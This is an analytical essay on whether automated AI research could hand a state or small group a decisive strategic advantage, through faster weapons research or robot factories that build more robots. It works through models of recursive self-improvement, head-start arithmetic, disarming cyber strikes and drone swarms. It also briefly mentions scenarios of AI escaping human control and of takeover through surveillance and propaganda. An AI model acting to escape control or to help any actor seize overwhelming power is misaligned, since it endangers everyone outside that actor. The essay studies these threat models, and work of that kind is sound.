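# Weapons Development and Robot Manufacturing as Sources of Decisive Advantage from Automated Research

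## Research automation, self-improvement and decisive advantage

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of human researchers and engineers. AI companies have taken it furthest in their own field, where most work happens on computers and a quick test can often show whether a change helped. Spillover is the use of this research ability in another field, such as robotics or weapons design.

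A state, a company or a small group could gain an overwhelming lead by setting millions of cheap AI researchers to work on weapons, or on machines that build more machines. This could happen even without the runaway that people usually worry about, in which AI systems improve themselves so fast that whoever owns them leaves everyone else behind.

### How far automation has gone

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It counts any use of AI to carry out parts of this work as automation, from a tool that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that do all the research. A single percentage for automation can therefore leave unclear which stages AI carries out and how much of each it does.

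The most cited figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March. "Led" means that Claude did the work itself while people supervised at a high level. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so it is better evidence of a steep rise than of the exact level.

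Tests reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) suggest that Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Another trial examined how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected scores in a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97%, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and its staff in choosing which problems to work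 on.

A small team from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether these abilities speed up AI progress itself. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The speedup estimate ranges widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when the comparison includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

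Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that researchers would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of AI progress. AI capabilities depend on better algorithms and on more computing power for training ("compute"). If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times faster to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If those two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, about 4 to 9 times. Because researchers make the easy discoveries first, Cotra raises the final guess to about 10 times.

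On this calculation, a tenfold increase in research labour only doubles progress. Compute is a bottleneck because it does not speed up when the other steps do, which limits overall progress. Research that depends on physical tests would have its gains reduced in the same way, possibly by more.

### Recursive self-improvement and the parameter r

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Anthropic uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. In June 2026 the company wrote that this had not yet happened and was not inevitable.

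Two effects pull against each other in such a loop. Better AI amounts to a larger and abler research workforce, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, express the balance between the two as a single number, r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times that AI software doubles in quality when research effort doubles and the stock of chips stays the same. Once AI does all the research, there are three cases:

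- If r is below 1, diminishing returns win and progress fades.
- If r equals 1, the effects cancel and progress holds steady.
- If r is above 1, the growing workforce wins and progress accelerates for as long as r stays there.

The mathematics behind this is short. Let A stand for software quality and E for the effective amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

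dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, AI supplies all the labour, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

The paper uses historical estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Averaging their figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months. If r were 0.7 instead (say λ = 0.7 and β = 1), each doubling would take about 23% longer than the last, and progress would keep slowing.

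These estimates are too imprecise to support strong conclusions, because the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields reach well below 1.

The historical data also come from years when compute grew very fast, so some gains attributed to software may have come from the added compute, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and counting those would raise r.

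Compute for experiments may matter more than any of this. If testing a new idea takes proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot produce the explosion. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether testing does require that much more compute. Training runs of three months or more and tasks that resist automation could also slow the loop. However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

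### Three meanings of "without recursive self-improvement"

People who set recursive self-improvement aside may have any of three situations in mind, and the prospects for a lasting lead differ between them.

**AI stays at one level and is widely used.** Anthropic considers this unlikely but still expects large changes if it happens, with companies of 100 people doing the work of 1,000. The effects depend heavily on the level at which AI stops. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) a day and that a researcher's daily work takes about 500,000, which makes the output equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes AI as good as an expert, at today's running costs. If progress stopped just after AI reached that level, there would be no self-improvement, but the research workforce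 would still be larger than any country has ever had. A lead would then have to come from owning more chips or putting the AI to use sooner.

**AI improves at its ordinary pace.** Here progress depends on a steady supply of inputs from outside the loop, chiefly chips, money and people. This pace is already fast. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude models could do software tasks that take a person four minutes, and that two years later they could do tasks that take 12 hours. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, AI chip production roughly doubles every year, which would double the number of AI workers even if the software didn't change. METR's finding makes the boundary of this category less clear, since AI assistance already seems to account for part of the pace.

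**The loop starts and fizzles out.** Even an r above 1 must eventually fall below it, because software runs into physical limits. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and might compress as many as ten. In 80,000 Hours' example of the three-year case, 10 million digital workers become about 270 million within the year, and they also become smarter. A burst like that can lengthen a leader's head start, meaning how much earlier it reaches a capability than its nearest rival. If the rival is six months behind, the leader will have made a year and a half of progress at the ordinary pace by the time the rival's own burst begins. The gap may close again once the leader's burst is over, so what the leader does in the meantime matters a great deal.

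### Robots that build robots

Robots could multiply through a separate loop, in which robots and automated factories build more robots, factories, solar panels and chip plants, which in turn increase production. This accelerating growth is called an industrial explosion. It is usually measured by its doubling time, which is how long the number of robots or total output takes to double.

Robots that build more robots could keep increasing output without smarter AI, because output grows with the number of workers, tools and factories. Doubling all three can roughly double output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Today a company can double its factories but cannot manufacture people to staff them, so growth stays slow. Robots that could replace human workers would remove that limit, and every robot could run the same software. Several growth models start from this assumption.

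The AI would have to be good enough for robots to do nearly every job in the chain, from mining to chipmaking. 80,000 Hours accepts that the jobs robots cannot do, or that governments do not let them do, might prevent the loop from starting. The loop would also be slower than a software loop, running over perhaps five to 20 years rather than months, because each round of factories takes time to build. It could continue for much longer, though, because its limits are energy and materials.

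### What makes an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his 2014 definition, under which an actor has such an advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A state with an ordinary military lead may win most of its wars, or win them with fewer losses, while its rivals can still make an attack on them ruinous. The clearest example is a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A lead in aircraft or missiles that leaves the other side's second strike intact is not decisive by this definition. The definition also concerns what an actor could do, so a country might hold such an advantage and never use it.

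Automated research could lead to a decisive advantage by a military or an industrial route. On the military route, a leader uses cheap research labour to improve its weapons and defences faster than others can copy or counter them. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, for instance in cyberspace. On the industrial route, AI and robots supply cheap labour of every kind, which builds more factories, and the leader's economy grows until every other economy is tiny by comparison. Forethought points out that a country could in principle do this without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The two routes can also overlap, because a new weapon has little effect until factories produce it in quantity, and a large enough industry could overwhelm its rivals with weapons that already exist.

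## The case that automated research could produce decisive weapons

The best-known statement of the military route is *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the 2024 series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He expects a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) to bring "complete dominance", including the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them.

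*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a dominance doctrine, which holds that AI that does AI research will give the leader in AI an advantage that nobody can close. The leader then uses this advantage to develop new weapons that let it neutralise its opponents cheaply and at little risk. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control its own AI. The paper contrasts this doctrine with an extinction doctrine, in which superintelligent AI escapes human control, and a replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over much human work without overturning the existing order. The dominance doctrine depends on recursive self-improvement to make the advantage impossible to close, so anyone who doesn't assume recursive self-improvement needs another explanation of how automated research would produce decisive weapons.

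Writers associated with this view differ considerably in how firmly they hold it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two grades of "superweapon" that AI might produce. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stays intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, and only this grade meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage. The paper advises states not to seek such a monopoly, because rivals would have good reason to sabotage the attempt and because an all-out race to automate AI research would probably end in a loss of human control.

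Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more tentative than Aschenbrenner. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he says what powerful AI "could" do and allows that the nuclear deterrent may still work. RAND, an American research organisation, treats decisive weapons as a contingency to plan for. Mitre's (2025) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, draws on a paper with Joel Predd. Mitre lists the sudden emergence of a "wonder weapon" first among the five problems but gives no probability for it. He also testified that, judging by the history of military innovation, being able to adopt a technology matters more than being first to the breakthrough.

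### From research labour to a generation's lead

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in AI models is supposed to become military domination, and calls Amodei's argument about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". The criticism is fair to the extent that nobody who thinks automated research could produce decisive weapons sets out every step of the argument in one place, but their writings do contain a connected argument.

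The case begins with a shortage of researchers. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), who interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI, observe in *AI and International Security* that the need for human researchers has set the pace of military science, made it expensive and kept it partly visible to outsiders. The United States has dealt with the shortage by outspending other countries. In 2016 it spent about $78 billion on defence research and development, more than seven times the combined total of the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Smaller states cannot spend this much. Aschenbrenner suggests that the main limit on North Korea's biological weapons programme may be how much its few top scientists can do.

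Anyone with enough AI would no longer face the shortage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, which could assign 10 million each to weapons research, drone manufacture and intelligence work. The total is large but not absurd, given Chan and colleagues' estimate that OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of about 20 million researchers.

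With that workforce, the argument goes, weapons science speeds up. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade. It would be as if armies had gone from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic jets and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that. Pruet and colleagues work through a similar case, in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, detection science would already be fifty years past where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired. Pruet and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. They consider the uncertainties too large for numerical estimates at present, and slow physical tests could keep the actual speedup well below tenfold.

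The next step in the argument is that a short head start becomes a long technological lead. Suppose two states start level, and one automates its weapons research *h* years before the other, which makes its progress *k* times as fast. By the time the rival automates, the leader has made *k* × *h* years' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival has made *h*, so the leader is (*k* − 1) × *h* years ahead.

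| Speed-up of weapons research | Gap after a 6-month head start | Gap after 9 months | Gap after 2 years | Gap after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 years | 0.75 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| 10 times | 4.5 years | 6.75 years | 18 years | 27 years |
| 30 times | 14.5 years | 21.75 years | 58 years | 87 years |

Aschenbrenner envisions a head start of one to three years, which at a tenfold pace gives a gap of 9 to 27 years. The upper end is a full generation of weapons. The actual American lead looks shorter. Dan Wang's article *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026) puts the leading US laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts, which at a tenfold pace gives a gap of four to seven years. Turning that lead into a 20-year gap would require research to run roughly 30 to 40 times as fast as before.

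The last step in the argument is that the rival cannot respond in time. If the rival automates at the same pace, the gap stops growing but doesn't close. The rival is still only months of calendar time from designing whatever the leader has just designed, so the leader would have to build its new weapons, and use them or threaten to, within about the length of its original head start.

Recursive self-improvement would widen the gap further, so the leader would no longer need to hurry. Aschenbrenner relies on it when he claims that even a lead of months could be decisive. If self-improvement is fast enough, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from something much stronger.

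A large advantage in chips might have the same effect without any recursive self-improvement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one (Freedom Frequency gives roughly seven) and argues that, as AI improves, compute increasingly turns into extra researchers and workers. If labour and physical testing matter equally in weapons research, as Cotra supposed of labour and compute in AI research, nine times the labour would give three times the pace. If the leader moved at ten times the old speed, its rival would move at a little over three times the old speed and fall behind by another six to seven years of progress each year. This estimate generously assumes that both sides have equally good software and that neither steals from the other. Parrack concludes from the same advantage that the United States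 has room to slow down.

Much of the chain from automated research to decisive weapons needs only large numbers of competent automated researchers, which could fill the shortage of labour and advance familiar lines of work, such as better sensors and aircraft. Mitre's example of a system worth planning for is the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people, and the example is striking mostly because of their number. Aschenbrenner writes that "no godlike advances are necessary". Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* adds that a million-fold increase in research effort would bring a very large one-time gain even if AI progress never became self-sustaining. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI research that speeds up without an intelligence explosion might be enough to outpace rivals.

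The argument requires superhuman AI if it assumes a head start of only a few months or relies on weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks et al. both emphasize such weapons. No one can assess a weapon without a description, so appealing to unknown inventions cannot raise confidence in the argument very much. But Pruet et al. point out that quantum algorithms for breaking encryption and the gene-editing tool CRISPR came as surprises, so a list of foreseeable weapons is probably incomplete.

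### What a generation's lead is worth

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a lead of this size decides wars is the 1991 Gulf War. By Aschenbrenner's figures, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

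This is good evidence that ordinary engineering improvements, combined, can make a large army nearly helpless. It also fits the version of the argument that assumes only competent AI researchers, because nothing on the list required a scientific revolution.

The comparison fits a future contest less well in other respects. The coalition had already built its equipment in quantity, and its crews had trained with it for years, whereas automated research would at first produce a lead in designs. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well forces assimilate it. The 100-hour ground war also followed more than five weeks of bombing. Most important, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition wanted only to drive it out of Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The war therefore provides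 little evidence about whether a technological lead would be enough to defeat an opponent that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, or to achieve an aim as large as world domination.

In a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet failed to secure the governments it wanted. Mateusz takes this as a reason to doubt that the United States could soon gain an advantage that would let it impose its values on China without unacceptable moral harm. The examples slightly overstate the difficulty. In Afghanistan and in Iraq in 2003, American forces removed the existing government within about two months, and the failure came during the years of occupation that followed. They show that defeating an army is easier than ruling a country. A leader that wanted only to disarm its rivals,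 or that cared little about casualties, would avoid much of the difficulty.

Mateusz's other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have responded to attempts at contact with violence. The technological gap between them and outsiders is as wide as any on Earth, yet they still live as they choose. As Mateusz partly concedes, this is because outsiders have little to gain there and do not want to harm them. A great power would be unwise to count on the same restraint.

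Other comparisons involve a much larger gap than the one in the Gulf War. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. The two are about 450 years apart, so by the arithmetic above the leader's weapons research would have to run about 150 times as fast as before. That is far faster than a century of progress in a decade, and the image is better read as rhetoric than as an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. The Spaniards had steel, guns and horses, but they also had tens of thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox was killing the defenders.

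Nuclear weapons may be the most instructive precedent, and Aschenbrenner calls them perhaps the only comparable one. The United States was the only country to have them from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. It had few bombs at first and did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, although Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes. A leader with automated research might have a much greater advantage, but it would also have to decide whether to use it before rivals caught up.

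### What the weapons would have to achieve

A leader in automated research that faced a nuclear power would need weapons that also prevent retaliation. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* lists the usual candidates as a fully disarming cyberattack, a way to make the battlefield or the enemy's nuclear arsenal transparent, and AI that outthinks human commanders. Other writers add missile defence and drone swarms. Each would have to meet different requirements.

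**Finding submarines and mobile launchers.** Three NATO countries and Russia rely on missile submarines that their enemies cannot find. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors and analysis could locate even the quietest of today's boats, as well as mobile launchers on land. This work looks like an extension of existing research. Pruet and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI was showing promise in the search for materials that would make more sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, though there was no confirmed breakthrough. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would have to locate every boat at sea at the same time, keep track of them all, and destroy them before any could fire, so detecting submarines more often would not be enough. If it missed even one, it might lose several cities. It would also have to trust the system enough to risk those cities without ever having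 tried it in war.

**Missile defence.** A defence that stopped every missile would make the rival's arsenal useless wherever it was hidden. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99%. The remaining three or so would have been catastrophic if they had carried nuclear warheads. The United States tried to build an impermeable shield during the Cold War under the Strategic Defense Initiative, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that it proved unfeasible despite heavy investment. If the leader strikes first, the shield has to stop only the missiles that survive. Finding some of the launchers and intercepting some of the missiles could therefore be enough together, even if neither would be enough alone. Aschenbrenner also proposes using robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

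**Cyber operations.** Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would find and exploit so many weaknesses that the victim could not strike back in cyberspace. That would upset the military balance in important regions, but the victim would still have its missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly class a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure as subnuclear. To be decisive, an attack would also have to disable all the victim's nuclear forces at once, including systems cut off from public networks, for long enough for the attacker to act. Aschenbrenner thinks early superintelligence might do this by hacking alone.

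Cyber operations are nonetheless the candidate closest to what AI can do now. Amodei writes that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Software needs no factory, so this is the only candidate that a company or small group might develop without a state's resources. AI could also help defenders find and repair their own weaknesses faster, and Amodei sees at least some hope that defence will keep up.

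**Drone swarms.** Amodei describes a possible "unbeatable army" of millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by powerful AI and all coordinated by an even more powerful one. AI research could make one country's drones better than anyone else's and quicker to manufacture. Much of that work is competent engineering, and the war in Ukraine has already shown how effective cheaper, less autonomous drones can be. Amodei argues that defenders hoping to stop these drones with their own could match them in quality or numbers only if they had comparable AI.

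A swarm that could beat every conventional army would give its owner only subnuclear dominance if a nuclear threat could still make the owner stop. Aschenbrenner argues that small, stealthy drones could find and sabotage nuclear forces, but they would again have to find all of those forces. Amodei suggests that a takeover might proceed through surveillance and propaganda, without a clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. Either way, factories would have to build the drones in enormous numbers, as they would Aschenbrenner's interceptors.

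## The case that automated factories could outproduce every rival

An industrial explosion could let a leader win by building more drones and interceptors than its rivals. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, modeled how fast it would run. Both concluded that the number of robots and factories could double in about a year once production no longer needs people.

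Economists had considered this kind of growth before. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, weighed nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, to the claim that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically even if nothing else changed, but that automating research alone might not. Their result is a theoretical reason to think the industrial route can work without recursive self-improvement.

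### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI does the planning and engineering and directs human workers, who do the physical work. Production can therefore rise before anyone has built a capable robot. They multiply three gains, of about 2, 3 and 2 times, to estimate a roughly tenfold increase in physical output. With gains of 1.5, 2 and 1.5 times, the increase would be only 4.5-fold.

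In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reports that an American plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant in its industry. He estimates that AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants, because the rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. Better management of existing plants could therefore supply only a small part of a tenfold rise. Most of it would have to come from other sources, such as office workers moving into physical jobs or plants running longer hours.

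In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and fully automated factories build more robots and more factories. Both models describe this stage, which has a doubling time of about a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble products with atomic precision. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. Nobody has built such an industry, so the third stage is much more speculative than the second.

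### Two routes to a doubling time of one year

Davidson and Hadshar reach their estimate for robot factories in two ways. One compares the annual output of American factories, about $2.6 trillion, with the value of their buildings and equipment, about $5.4 trillion. Their page gives both figures in billions, but they must be trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2024) puts manufacturing output at $2.68 trillion for 2022, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a commercial copy of the Bureau's capital accounts, values the assets of the accommodation industry alone at $579 billion.

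Factories make goods worth as much as themselves in about 2.1 years (5.4 divided by 2.6). To do it in one year, they would have to produce about twice as much with the same equipment. That is a far smaller gain than Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed labour, and many plants stand idle at night and at weekends. The weak point in this argument is that factories also depend on mines, power stations and railways, whose equipment would have to double too.

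The other calculation starts from a single robot, which costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year (8,000 hours at $30 an hour). The robot earns back its price in five months, but it can't make another robot without tools, factory space and electricity, and these have to double as well. If each robot needed another $140,000 worth of these, the whole set would cost $240,000 and pay for itself in a year.

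This calculation values the robot's work at human wages, which would fall once robots became plentiful. The $240,000 therefore indicates how much work the robot can physically do, but its owner would not earn that much for long.

### How learning curves shorten later doublings

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it, a pattern that economists call a learning curve. If each new robot takes less labour and material than the last, the existing robots can double their number sooner. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many times production has to double before cost halves. The estimates are 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware industries, 2 to 10 for energy, and about 3 for the whole economy. Computer chips are the extreme case, at 0.2. Davidson and Hadshar judge from these estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before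 its growth rate doubles.

The difference between one and five is large. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes steadily less time, the robot population grows as follows.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time until there are 32 times as many robots | Time until there are about 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |
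| 5 | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
| No learning | 5 years | 10 years |

In the top row the doubling times shrink so fast that the robots would become infinitely numerous after two years, so something must slow them down first. Construction time is one candidate. Binder describes a simple economy in which new equipment starts work only after a delay of *L* years. If it would grow at rate *a* without the delay, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies

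g = a × e^(−gL)

Suppose that *a* is 0.8 a year and the delay is six months. The economy then doubles in 14 months, compared with 10 without the delay. If learning made its equipment 40 times as productive, it would still take two months to double, compared with about eight days without the delay. Learning can therefore speed up growth a great deal at first, but further productivity gains have less and less effect unless builders also learn to work faster.

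One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that the historical curves describe human engineers and that more intelligent systems should learn more from each unit, which would make growth faster than in the table. But most industries took years over each doubling, and some of the improvement may have come from research done during those years rather than from production itself.

### Input-output tables and the maximum growth rate

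Binder's model leaves out learning. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work people can do, at a competitive cost. It assumes no other new technology and no recursive self-improvement. Robots take over the jobs in today's factories and do them with today's methods.

The model is based on input-output tables, which are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. The entry for aluminium, for example, gives the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of the metal. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Using these tables is better than comparing factory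 output with factory capital, because the tables include the mines and power stations.

A simple example shows how to calculate a growth rate from such tables. Suppose an economy has only machine tools and generators. Each tool can build one new item a year, either another tool or a generator, and uses half of one generator's electricity. With 60 tools and 30 generators, the economy has exactly the electricity it needs and builds 60 new items a year. If 6 of the original 90 items wear out in that year, the stock grows by 54, or 60%. As long as the economy keeps adding two tools for every generator, it doubles about every 18 months.

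Now suppose that the 90 items were 80 tools and 10 generators. There would be enough electricity for only 20 tools, so the economy could build only 20 new items in a year while 60 tools stood idle. The mix of industries matters as much as the total. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix that grows fastest and the rate at which it grows. In Binder's version the condition is

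x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, and *Dx* is the output that replaces worn-out equipment. *B* gives the equipment that each unit of output requires, so *gBx* is the new equipment needed to grow at rate *g*. Nothing is left over for consumers. Solving the equation gives the maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

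### What the tables imply

The most recent detailed American tables describe 2017 and cover 402 industries. Binder's calculation uses 398 of them and adds two more, robots and data centres, to replace human labour. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it works around the clock. A server with its share of the data centre costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 people, assuming AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by a factor of 10,000.

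The series adds the complications one at a time. Converted to months, its doubling times are:

| Assumption, added to those above it | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run around the clock, with realistic stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
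| Construction and installation take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume roughly half of output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder's essay sums this up as a doubling roughly every year, or well under two years with construction delays. It also says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Halving reinvestment halves the growth rate, so an economy that reinvested everything would double in about 10 months. The 20-month figure therefore seems to leave out construction delays and more expensive materials. With those included, the doubling time in the bottom row of the table is 26 months for plants that run around the clock. That growth is still more than ten times as fast as any rich country's today.

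The essay also states that a tenfold increase in the cost of both robots and computing would not significantly affect growth. But in the series, that increase raises the doubling time from 11 to 18 months for plants that run around the clock, and from 15 to 25 months for plants that keep today's hours.

In an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder repeats the calculation for 18 rich countries and gets similar rates for nearly all of them, so the result is not specific to the United States. He found no reliable data for China, but expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

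Today's methods are probably not the best ones for an economy of robots. Factories without people don't need offices or payroll departments, and their vehicles don't need cabs for drivers. Fast growth also favours cheap equipment that wears out soon, since a machine built to last 30 years will do almost all its work after the economy has become far larger. Some old methods could become useful again. A steel mill of 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but used less machinery per ton, which would be an advantage if robots are cheap. Binder estimates that such changes together would give a doubling time of four to eight months without any new invention. He is more confident about the savings from eliminating offices than about the other changes.

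### The start-up years

An economy can grow at the maximum rate only after it has the right mix of industries, and the American economy is far from that mix. In terms of the small example, the country has plenty of equipment, but much of it is the wrong kind. Machinery makes up about 1% of output today and would have to make up 17%, and construction would have to rise from about 5% to nearly 20%.

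Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to move from one mix to the other while people keep consuming what they do now. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country makes so little of them now. Energy production grows most slowly, and Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. If plants run around the clock, half of output is invested, and new equipment takes half a year to start work, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. In the version without construction delays, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

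A simpler calculation in the same part shows that the size of the initial investment matters little, because growth compounds. If investors put 13% of national output into automated industry each year, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. However, compounding can't make up for starting late.

These times are a best case in one respect, because the model has a single planner who knows the whole path in advance and robots that can do every job from the first day. Real investors would make mistakes and learn how to automate as they went. However, much of the shift toward machinery and automation might already have happened by the time AI could do all the work.

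### Tasks that resist automation, raw materials and regulation

Many economists expect much slower growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that production is a chain of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the tasks machines do badly limit total output. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), Jones and Tonetti's model projects output about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100.

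Binder replies that people freed from automated work can do the work that remains. If humans still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At a doubling a year that would take a little over four years, and he thinks someone would probably have automated the last tasks by then. The arithmetic is right if the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. But a delivery driver can't quickly learn to repair chipmaking equipment, and if only a few specialists can do those jobs, production would reach its limit much sooner. The limit would also be lower if more tasks were left to people. With one task in four, output could grow only fourfold. In a contest between states, rivals would catch up with a leader that got stuck at 20 times its original size.

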